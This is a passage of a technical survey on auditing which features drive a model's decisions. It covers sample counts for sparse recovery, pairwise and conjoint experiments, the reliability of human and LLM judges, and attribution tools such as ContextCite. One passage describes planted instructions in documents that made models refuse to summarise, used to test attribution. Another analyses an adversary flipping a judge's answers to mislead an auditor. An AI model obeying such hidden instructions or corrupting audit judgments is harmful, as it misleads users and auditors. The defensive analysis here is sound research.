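P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s₁ − s₂))).

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature i in the two responses, the difference in scores is

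s₁ − s₂ = x₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + xₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

This is the same logistic model, with differences between the two responses' features in place of the features themselves. The auditor can therefore compute tallies from these differences as before, counting a preference for the first response as +1 and for the second as −1. A feature that both responses share cancels out, so the auditor learns nothing about it from that comparison.

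When the auditor sets the features of both responses by coin toss, each feature differs between the responses in half of the comparisons. In that half the difference is 2 or −2, which makes up for the comparisons in which it is 0. For the loan model with equal weights and no noise, the correlation method needs about 250 comparisons, against 220 single verdicts. With heavy noise, it can need fewer comparisons than single verdicts. The difference between two scores has twice the variance of one score, so if a comparison is no noisier than a single verdict, the count at σ² = 50 falls from 2,800 verdicts to about 1,500 comparisons. If the judge instead makes a separate error about each response, the noise variance doubles too and the saving disappears. Each comparison also requires two responses from the model.

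Comparisons have a clearer advantage with masks, because masking can leave nearly every application passing. If the auditor instead asks which of two masked versions is stronger, each wins about half the time.

Comparisons collected for other purposes are harder to interpret because nobody randomised the features. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits logistic weights for 19 language-model judges over 87 attributes of responses. It also checks how well single attributes predict the labels in 17 datasets. Choosing the wordier response agrees with 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. The difference comes partly from what the labels measure and partly from how each dataset's builders paired the responses. An auditor who used only one of these datasets could get the sign of the weight for length wrong.

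### Learning sparse preferences

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, ask how well one can estimate the weights from comparisons when only k features matter. They measure the average squared error in the predicted score differences. The best possible error is of order

k log(d/k) / n,

where d is their number of features and n their number of comparisons. Without sparsity it is of order d/n. For a thousand features of which five matter, k log(d/k) is about 38, so sparsity reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 26, up to constants. Apart from constants, the one-bit answers cost nothing extra, since sparse regression with graded answers has the same error rate.

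Exhaustive search reaches this rate by fitting weights to every possible set of k features and keeping the set that makes the observed choices most likely. The fast alternative replaces the limit of k features with the lasso's penalty, so it doesn't need to know k. Yao and colleagues prove two bounds for it:

- In general, the error is at most of order √(k log d / n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.
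- Under an extra condition, it is at most of order k log d / n, so halving it takes twice as many.

The extra condition rules out features that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose "has a salaried job" and "has sent a payslip" almost always appear together. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then barely changes any prediction, so the data can't be used to determine how the weight is divided between them. The condition requires every change in the weights that is concentrated on at most k features to noticeably affect the score differences. An auditor who sets features independently can usually satisfy this condition, but someone working with existing responses often can't.

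The condition also makes the faster rate less general. It implies that the sum of the squared differences over all d features averages at least d/2. Yao and colleagues treat the maximum Euclidean length of the vector of differences as a constant, but it must be at least √(d/2), which is about 22 for a thousand features. In the Bradley–Terry model at a fixed noise level, the constant in their bound grows exponentially with that maximum length. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the error falls with more comparisons than for how it depends on the number of features. A closer analysis could probably fix this, because only a few features affect the true score.

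Their experiments support using sparsity for prediction. In simulations with 100 features, the penalised method had a lower error than ordinary maximum likelihood, especially when few features mattered or there were few comparisons. They then trained *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score responses, on datasets including one with 76,300 comparisons. When they trained the whole model, a penalty on the final layer improved accuracy by 0.9% for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models. When they trained only the final layer of the Llama model, which has 2,048 inputs, the gain was at least 3%.

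These experiments are weaker evidence that a small, fixed support exists. The method kept 92 of the 2,048 inputs (about 4.5%) with 800 comparisons and 154 (7.5%) with 3,200. A second dataset gave nearly the same percentages. If a few inputs determined the preferences, the number kept should level off as comparisons are added. The growth fits better with many weak features, although the penalty also shrank as the data grew. In any case, the inputs to the final layer are internal quantities that an outside auditor can't switch on and off.

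### Conjoint experiments

Social scientists have long used the correlation method, under the name *conjoint experiment*. They show people profiles with randomly chosen attributes, ask them to choose, and average the choices. In a typical example, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), each participant made eight choices between two hiring systems described by six attributes, such as the error rate and whether rejected applicants could ask for a human review. The researchers drew every attribute independently, with all levels equally likely.

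The usual result is the *average marginal component effect*, which Jens Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes from a reference level to another, averaged over the other attributes. For a yes/no attribute set by coin toss, it equals the expected correlation, which is 0.375 in the noiseless loan model with equal weights. Dividing a feature's tally by the number of probes therefore estimates its component effect.

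A conjoint study usually has a short list of attributes and measures the effect of each, while the auditor has a thousand and wants to know which have any effect. Both approaches average over the other features, so both miss a parity. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that researchers settle for this average because there are too many combinations to measure separately. To study an interaction, they recompute the effect among profiles that share another attribute.

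*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) avoids the problem by testing every combination of the chosen attributes. In the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored invented freelancers against project descriptions. The model penalized minority candidates more when they also had a weaker reputation or only some of the required skills, a difference that averaging over all candidates would have hidden. But testing every combination of 20 yes/no attributes would take about a million profiles, so the approach works only for short lists of attributes.

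The best-known conjoint experiment is the Moral Machine, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put similar dilemmas to 75 language-model configurations. He varied nine factors, including age, species and the number of people, in 10,000 scenarios per configuration, or 5,000 for those that reason at length before answering. He compared the nine factors' effects on each configuration's choices with their effects on human choices. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance between the two sets of effects by about 21%, but size explained only half of the variation.

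### Very unequal weights in shopping agents

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran a randomised choice experiment that shows how unequal the weights can be. They built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions, assigning tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and varying prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Three models from 2025 then chose what to buy, giving 3,756 to 3,953 usable choices per model. Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

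| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| "Only X Remaining" tag | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight of the top row is about nine times that of the "Sponsored" tag, nearly the same ratio as in the loan example. The top row's estimate is 27 standard errors from zero, and the tag's is 2. Two standard errors are enough to report an effect when the researchers chose the tag in advance, but in a search among a thousand features with no effect, nearly 50 would look at least as strong by chance.

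By the same approximation as before, a feature's effect has to be about 5 standard errors from zero to stand out reliably in such a search. If the published errors are scaled to that threshold, an auditor would need roughly 130 choices to detect the effect of the top row and about 24,000 to detect the effect of the "Sponsored" tag. With the original 4,000 pages, the auditor would easily find the top-row effect but would probably miss the tag's effect.

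The weights can also change during a long audit. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. Pooling answers from both versions could make a strong position effect look like no effect, so the auditor has to use one version throughout.

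## Noise in human and automated judges

When a judge marks the loan model's letters of advice as favourable or unfavourable, some of the marks will be wrong. Random errors multiply the number of probes needed by a factor that doesn't depend on n, so it still grows with log n. Errors that follow some feature of the application or the letter are worse, because they put that feature into the recovered support, and more probes only strengthen the evidence for it.

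### Errors on close calls and errors at a fixed rate

Some judges err mainly on close calls. The σ² term in the bound describes this kind of error, since noise of a given size can change the answer only when the score is near zero. Yao and colleagues treat people's inconsistency in comparing responses the same way. With Gaussian probes, the score s and the noisy score s + z are Gaussian variables with correlation

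ρ = √(k / (k + σ²)),

and two such variables have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. If d is the share of probes on which the judge disagrees with the noise-free answer, then ρ = cos(πd). Noise shrinks each relevant feature's expected correlation with the answers by the factor ρ. The correlation method needs a number of probes proportional to the inverse square of that correlation, so close-call errors multiply the number by

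1 / cos²(πd).

Other judges err at the same rate p whatever the score, for instance by pressing the wrong button. The answer then keeps its sign with probability 1 − p and changes it with probability p. This shrinks every expected correlation by the factor 1 − 2p and multiplies the number of probes by

1 / (1 − 2p)².

Plan and Vershynin calculate the loss of correlation for both kinds of error, and these two factors follow from their formulas.

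Noise also raises the information limit. If errors occur at a fixed rate p, an answer carries at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy, so the limit grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − h(p)). For close-call errors, the table uses the average information in an answer to a Gaussian probe.

| Share of answers wrong | Close calls, correlation method | Close calls, limit for any method | Fixed rate, correlation method | Fixed rate, limit for any method |
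|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 34 |

A judge's errors add fewer probes when they fall on close calls, because the auditor learns little from those answers even when they are correct. Auditing the loan model takes 240 Gaussian probes without noise. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, it takes about 370 when the errors are close calls and nearly 700 when they are not.

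In every row, the limit grows by a larger factor than the correlation method's count, so a noisy judge narrows the gap between the fast method and exhaustive search. When the judge errs at a fixed rate p close to one half, 1 − h(p) is approximately (1 − 2p)² / (2 ln 2), so the gap shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. When the errors occur on close calls, it shrinks by a factor of slightly more than 2.

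The general theorem of Mazumdar and Sangwan covers both kinds of error, because the expected answer still depends on the probe only through the score. A fixed error rate of 20% has the same effect on the correlation method as a noise variance of 1.8k, so the number of probes needed still grows as k log n, but with a larger constant.

### Asking the same judge twice

An auditor rarely knows the noise-free answers, but can send each response to the judge twice and measure r, the share of responses that get two different marks. If the errors are independent, the auditor can calculate directly from r how many extra probes the noise requires.

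- For errors at a fixed rate, the marks differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so r = 2p(1 − p). This makes 1 − 2r equal to (1 − 2p)², and the factor is 1 / (1 − 2r).
- For close-call errors, the two noisy scores have correlation k / (k + σ²), which therefore equals cos(πr). The factor is 1 / cos(πr).

The second factor is never larger than the first, so the auditor gets a range without knowing which kind of error the judge makes. If the marks differ 10% of the time, the range is 1.05 to 1.25.

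Many papers instead report *Cohen's κ*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When passes and fails are equally common, κ between two sets of marks is 1 − 2r, so the fixed-rate factor is 1/κ. The same holds for two different judges if they are equally unreliable and err independently. When one set of marks is known to be correct, κ is 1 − 2p and the factor is 1/κ².

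*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides the figures for the second calculation. The study tested 21 language-model judges in about 541,000 judgments, partly on JudgeBench, which has 350 response pairs labeled for objective correctness. κ ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On pairs this hard, the factor would therefore be about 14 with Mixtral as the judge and 1.3 with Claude.

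### How consistent judges are

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four model judges mark the same pairs of responses ten times each at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, with 5,000 comparisons, two runs gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

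The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) were less consistent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged each of 29 pairs of similarly good responses 50 times, at temperature 1 and with the responses in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. If only two verdicts occur for each pair, two runs differ at most about 21% of the time. At temperature 0, the share of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

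People can be even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, then chose again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. People agree more often when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a response was an instance of a particular violation, and two people gave the same yes/no label in 88.9% of 90 comparisons. A language-model judge agreed with people nearly as often, in 86.7% of 180 comparisons.

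| Judge | Two answers differ | Factor if errors are close calls | Factor if errors have a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ayyagari) | 0.13% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Ayyagari) | 4.9% | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Ayyagari) | 9.7% | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Two people, violation labels (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 11% | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini (Yagubyan) | up to 21% | up to 1.3 | up to 1.7 |
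| Same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 32% | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The last row is the least certain. With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, so the fixed-rate factor could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 7.

The close-call column probably fits language models better. In Ayyagari's data on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5% of the comparisons showed some disagreement over ten runs, and in 26% of those a single run differed from the other nine. If every verdict had the same small chance of being wrong, these figures would be about 23% and 89%. The threshold model with Gaussian scores predicts 14% and 35%. The judge gave the same verdict every time on most comparisons and often switched verdicts on a few. Yagubyan's results show a similar pattern, with 14 of the 29 pairs averaging 2.9% minority verdicts and the other 15 averaging 23.6%.

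The evidence for people is more mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some again much later with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. A one-point change reverses a pass/fail answer only if the cut-off lies between the two ratings, so these annotators would have erred only on close calls. Much of the disagreement between people also involves ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

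Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat 26% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 41% of those they had called "slightly better". 26% is high for clear preferences, and there were so few comparisons that the difference between the two groups could be chance.

### Errors that asking again doesn't reveal

Some judges make the same mistake every time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models as judges on 100 pairs of responses. Repeating a pair in the same order never changed a verdict, but swapping the two responses changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the model. An auditor who only repeated pairs in the same order would conclude that these judges had no noise.

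Order effects can considerably increase the number of probes needed. If the auditor randomises the order, and the order alone decides a share q of the verdicts, those verdicts are random with respect to the features. Every expected correlation then shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, and the number of probes grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − q)², which is 1.5 for the best of the four judges and 3.6 for the worst. If the order decides only close calls, the number of probes grows by factors of about 1.06 and 1.5 instead.

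Norman and colleagues also found two judges that were consistent but favored one position. Qwen 3 8B, also one of the four small models, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it chose one position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position 62.5% of the time. Most newer judges did better, and Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.4 percentage points away from 50%.

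The wording of the judge's instructions has a similar effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared how often each judge's answers changed when the request was reworded with how often they changed when it was repeated unchanged. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop was 0.181, on a task that used ratings on an ordered scale, and the next largest was 0.057. In Yagubyan's smaller test, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The auditor normally uses one prompt throughout, so repeating questions can't reveal these errors.

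An error that a judge repeats whenever it sees the same probe can still average out over many probes. For example, a judge may misread particular letters for reasons unrelated to the features, but each new random application contains a different letter, which the judge may read correctly. Let a be the share of probes on which the judge has a fixed wrong opinion, and f the rate of fresh errors each time it marks a probe. The correlation is multiplied by (1 − 2a)(1 − 2f), but having the judge mark each probe twice only helps estimate f. With a = 20% and f = 0, the two marks always agree, yet the audit needs 2.8 times as many probes as it would with an error-free judge. The auditor can estimate a only by comparing the judge with a more trusted source.

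Binary search is more vulnerable to noise because it relies on individual answers. If a judge keeps giving the same wrong answer about a letter, the auditor can test a different letter with the same score, made by changing statements already known to have no effect.

### Errors that follow a feature

A judge who is swayed by any mention of a car can cause "owns a car" to appear in the recovered support. The link can also be less direct. Suppose the judge tends to mark long letters as favourable, and the loan model writes an extra paragraph whenever the applicant has a phone contract. The phone contract then correlates with the marks even though it doesn't affect the advice.

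Suppose the judge follows the letter's length in a share q of cases, whatever the advice, and marks correctly otherwise. The phone contract has an expected correlation of q, and each real feature of the noiseless loan model has one of 0.375(1 − q), so the phone contract ranks above every real feature once q exceeds 27%. With 100 relevant statements, each real feature has a correlation of 0.08 before errors, and a q of just over 7% is enough. An auditor who doesn't know k and reports every feature whose tally is above a cut-off will include the phone contract at an even lower q.

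An auditor can remove the effect of position by randomising the order, since the order is then unrelated to every feature. If the application with a car always came first, the auditor would wrongly attribute the whole position effect to "owns a car". For Qwen 3 8B, the correlation between being first and winning is 0.38, as large as that of a real feature in the loan model.

Length is harder to randomise, because adding or removing statements changes it. Measurements conflict on how much it matters. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Finding a feature that weak among a thousand would take about 200,000 probes. However, they used a single set of instructions and caution against generalising. Ayyagari found a case where length seemed to matter. Three judges preferred Qwen3-235B's responses to those of Claude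 Opus 4.5, which were 43% shorter, but the preference became inconsistent once he adjusted for length. It is safest to record the length of every letter and check the tally for length along with the others.

Less obvious biases may be more dangerous, because the auditor won't think to record them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in its main experiment, compared responses that used a person's stored memories with responses that didn't. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. Automatic judges chose the responses with memories substantially more often than the participants did. On pairs where people had a clear preference, a language-model judge matched them only 59.6% of the time. If these errors were random, the auditor would need about 27 times as many probes. But the errors favor responses with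 memories, so an auditor relying on such a judge could wrongly conclude that personal references make people prefer a response.

A judge may also favour its own model family. In Ayyagari's tests on Arena-Hard, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, while three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Some of the responses were cut off at a length limit, which could also explain the difference.

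Human errors also lean in particular directions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human ratings used to train language models. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added random noise, removing them should have barely changed the average.

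### Errors chosen by an opponent

If the audited firm supplies the judge, someone might reverse particular answers to mislead the auditor. In the noiseless loan model with coin-toss probes, each reversal can lower a relevant feature's tally by 2 and raise an idle feature's tally by 2, so reversing a share τ of the answers can close a gap of 4τm. The expected gap is 0.375m. With enough probes, the correlation method therefore still finds the support as long as τ is below 0.375 / 4, or 9.4%.

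Two supports that share four statements predict different answers in 18.75% of coin-toss probes. If an opponent reverses half of those answers, or 9.4% of the total, both supports fit equally well, so no method can tolerate more than that. With about 100 relevant statements, the same calculation gives a limit of only 2%. Random errors are much less harmful. At a fixed rate of 9.4%, they would increase the number of probes needed by about 50%.

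Plan and Vershynin prove a guarantee for their convex method when an opponent reverses a fraction τ of the answers to Gaussian probes. Part of the error in the estimated weights grows with τ, and more probes don't reduce it. The number of probes required grows with the inverse sixth power of the desired accuracy, compared with the inverse square for random errors, though they think the sixth power can probably be improved.

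### Noisy pooled tests

The decoders for lists of requirements are especially sensitive to noise. COMP treats every pass as proof that the removed statements are idle. In the loan example with five requirements and 150 masks, each required statement is missing from about 19 masks, all of which should fail. If the judge gets one answer in ten wrong, there is only a 13% chance that all 19 fail. COMP will therefore usually mark most of the required statements as idle.

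A noisy version of COMP clears a feature only if enough of the masks that removed it pass. The correlation method also works with noise. By the Gaussian approximation used earlier, it needs about 210 masks without noise, if half of them pass, and about 330 when one answer in ten is wrong.

One-sided errors are easier to handle than symmetric ones. Aldridge and colleagues describe two kinds: *addition* noise, which turns a negative test positive, and *dilution* noise, which turns a positive test negative, as when a lot of healthy blood hides an infected sample. In an audit, addition noise means that some masks fail although every requirement is present, perhaps because the remaining text is garbled. Passes are still reliable, so COMP never clears a required statement, and at an error rate of 10% it needs only about 11% more masks. Dilution noise means that the judge sometimes overlooks a missing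 requirement. COMP can therefore clear a required statement, but every fail still proves that the mask removed something required. For either type at a rate of 10%, an answer can carry up to 0.76 bits, compared with 0.53 for symmetric errors.

Aldridge and colleagues write in the preface to their 2026 edition that researchers now understand noisy group testing much better than in 2019, but that more gaps remain than in the noiseless case.

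### Repeating and swapping

Repeated marking helps only modestly. If the auditor averages two marks of the same letter, the average is zero whenever they differ. The expected correlation of each feature stays the same, but the variance of the tallies falls by roughly r, the share of letters on which the marks differ, and the number of probes needed falls by the same share. For the people who differed from their earlier choice 32% of the time, marking everything twice would double the number of judgments per letter and reduce the number of probes by about 32%.

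The same rule applies to showing each pair in both orders. For the worst judge in *Will the Judge Flip?*, this would save 47% of the pairs. As long as fewer than half of the marks differ, the auditor learns more by judging a new probe than by judging the same one again. Repeats and swaps are worthwhile when the model's response costs more than the judgment.

Yagubyan recommends far more repetition. In his data, the majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. That reliability matters when the goal is a verdict on one particular pair, and in search methods where each answer determines the next probe. A tally adds up hundreds of answers, so they don't each have to be reliable.

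### Several judges

Majority votes among judges would be a powerful remedy if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they are far from it. Nine language models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-reasoning datasets, and the majority among 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The effective number of votes is

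number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that level of correlation, no number of further judges could raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

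On the dataset with only two possible labels, the panel was right 88.7% of the time and its best member 91.2%. If errors occur at a fixed rate, they multiply the number of probes needed by 1.67 for the panel and 1.47 for the best judge alone. An auditor using the panel would therefore need more probes, with nine judgments for each. Better methods of combining the votes, even those that used the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

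Agreement between automatic judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine language models agreed with one another more closely than human raters did on all five questions about a set of comments. On the question about status, agreement was 0.73 among the models and 0.54 among people, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kohli's results suggest that part of such agreement comes from shared mistakes.

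A second judge can still reveal errors that repeats can't. Ayyagari checked 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Twelve held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge. The auditor can divide the probes among several judges without adding more probes. If only one of nine judges favours long letters, the correlation of length with the pooled answers is a ninth of what it would be with that judge alone, but pooling doesn't reduce a bias that all nine share.

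### A human-labelled sample

The auditor can also search with an automatic judge and then have people check the result. Suppose the judge's answers produce a shortlist of ten features that includes the five real ones. If people are as inconsistent as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and err at a fixed rate, then by the same kind of Gaussian approximation, about 300 human labels on new random probes are enough to identify the right five with 95% probability. Searching all thousand features with human labels alone would take slightly more than 600.

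The saving is only about half, even with a much shorter list of candidates, because the number of probes grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The check also can't restore a feature that the automatic judge overlooked. Kohli cites a related 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues about evaluating models rather than searching for features. It shows that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

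The human labels need checking as well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which annotators label some items twice and are paid according to how often their two labels match. This discourages careless work, and differences between annotators don't affect the measurement. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of this kind while measuring something the auditor didn't ask about. To detect this, they suggest comparing how different groups of annotators respond to the same items, or asking annotators how they understood the question.

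## What experiments on language models show

The counts in the earlier sections are based on the assumptions that few features drive a model's behaviour and that their effects add up to a score. Experiments on language models support both assumptions fairly well when the features are sentences and the model answers a question from a document, but less well when the features are single words. Most of these experiments use graded answers, so they are better evidence for the assumptions than for how many pass/fail answers an auditor needs.

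### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, the tool that Yuan and colleagues ran on documents with repeated facts, has a design very close to the theory. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes its four-step method, which aims to find which sentences of a document led a language model to write a particular statement.

1. Record the model's response to the full document.
2. Remove each sentence with probability one half, and compute the probability that the model would give the same response to what remains. Repeat with new random masks.
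3. Convert each probability p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a weighted sum better.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the sentences to the logits with the lasso. The weight of a sentence is its score.

The third step fits the logistic model exactly. If the chance of a pass is 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)), its logit is βs, so the auditor sees the score s multiplied by the constant β, without the randomness of a single pass or fail.

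In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 masks, while testing one sentence at a time would have taken 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences the mask kept. Removing both sentences lowered the logit by about the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

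Across several datasets, 32 masks gave scores that matched or beat those from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. 64 to 256 masks could improve the scores further. An explanation with 32 masks takes about 32 times as much compute as the original response, although the model can process all the masks in parallel.

### Comparing 32 masks with the theory

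Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the low number with a known result about the lasso. If a statement depends on k of d sentences, and independent coin tosses decide which sentences each mask keeps, then on the order of k log d masks are enough. This is the same order as (k + σ²) log n when the noise is low.

The next table gives the constants for two equally important sentences among 98, with little or no noise. These are rough calculations, not published results, and most of the formulas are meant for much larger problems.

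| Method | Type of answer | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Any method (counting bound) | Pass/fail | 13 |
| Lasso, from its threshold | Graded | 18 |
| Correlation method, Gaussian probes | Pass/fail | 55 |
| Correlation method, coin-toss masks | Pass/fail | 75 |

The counting bound is 12.2 bits, the information needed to tell apart the 4,753 possible pairs of sentences. ContextCite's 32 masks are well above the lasso's threshold for two sentences. The threshold rises to about 28 masks for three equally important sentences and 37 for four, so 32 masks should start to fall short at around four. This fits the finding that more masks could improve the scores.

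In principle, pass/fail answers from 32 masks could be enough to identify the two sentences, but the correlation method would often choose the wrong ones. The number of masks needed also depends on the decision rule. If the answer passes only when both sentences are present, the auditor can remove a third of the sentences at a time, and COMP finds the pair with 95% probability from about 47 noiseless masks.

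### Are few features responsible?

To measure sparsity, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from a set of news articles and 1,000 from a set of questions about Wikipedia pages. The news articles averaged 32 sentences and the Wikipedia pages 103. They removed one sentence at a time and called it relevant if the probability of the model's statement changed by a factor of two or more. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even when the text was long.

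They also compared the lasso with ordinary regression, which doesn't favour weights of zero. The lasso needed only a few masks to predict accurately for new ones, as one would expect if most sentences have little effect.

A test with planted sentences is more convincing because the right answer is known in advance. The researchers hid instructions in documents to make the model misbehave, for example by refusing to summarise an article. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of the 91 attacks that worked on Llama-3-8B. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases in two sets of about 20 documents each. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise one article, about a town in New York State, even without the planted instruction. ContextCite traced that refusal mainly to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire.

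These planted instructions are an easy case because there is one strong feature to find. The evidence for ordinary documents comes from removing one sentence at a time, which can't detect a sentence whose content appears elsewhere. The true support may therefore be larger than the number of sentences that passed the test.

Sparsity also depends on what counts as a feature. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as features on the reading benchmark DROP, ContextCite predicted the effects of random masks less accurately. They suggest that it may need more masks, and that a statement may depend on many words at once or words may depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. This is a reason for an auditor to search by sentence first and split only the important sentences into words.

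### Do the effects add up?

If the effects of sentences add up, removing a whole paragraph should change the output by the sum of the changes from removing each sentence alone. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) checked this in *AttriBoT* on the reading benchmark HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two quantities.

They use this regularity to save computation. Their method removes one paragraph at a time, keeps the paragraphs with the largest effects, and then tests only the sentences in those. For a ten-paragraph document, the model might process ten shortened versions, after which the method tests only the sentences in the top two paragraphs. Reusing calculations for the text before each removal and using a smaller model from the same family for the first round can reduce computation further. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave scores that correlated highly with those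 of a 70-billion-parameter model. When a small model discarded half of the text units, the remaining half still contained 90% of the important ones. Combining the techniques can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster.

The correlation of 0.97 seems to conflict with the SPEX experiments on the same dataset, where LIME's weighted sums explained only 38% to 53% of the variance for the lengths reported earlier. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues removed one paragraph from an otherwise complete text, while the SPEX experiments used random masks that remove much more. If an answer needs two documents and a mask has already removed one, removing the other changes much less. Another likely reason is that a correlation can be high because most paragraphs have almost no effect by either measure and a few have a large effect by both.

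ContextCite's measure of fit has a similar limitation. It compares the predicted order of the masks with the actual order, so a weighted sum can score well even if it gets the sizes of the effects wrong. This matters little for finding the support, as long as the relevant sentences still have the highest weights, but an auditor who wants to predict the effect of removing several sentences together needs accurate sizes.

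### Learning from attention weights

An auditor with access to the inside of a model can avoid most of the model runs that masking requires. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. A language model has hundreds of components called attention heads, each with its own weights. Averaging the weights across heads gives good explanations for some models and poor ones for others.

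AT2 fits one coefficient per attention head so that the weighted attention to a piece of text predicts what happens when random masks remove it. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, or 64,000 passes through the model. After that, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of a single pass. ContextCite with 32 masks would also use 64,000 passes to explain 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves computation only when explaining more than 2,000 responses.

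AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new weighted sum for every response using many masks. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. These results are consistent with the information limit, which covers only what the auditor learns from the answers, because AT2 also uses information from attention weights.

### All leave-one-out effects from a fixed number of calls

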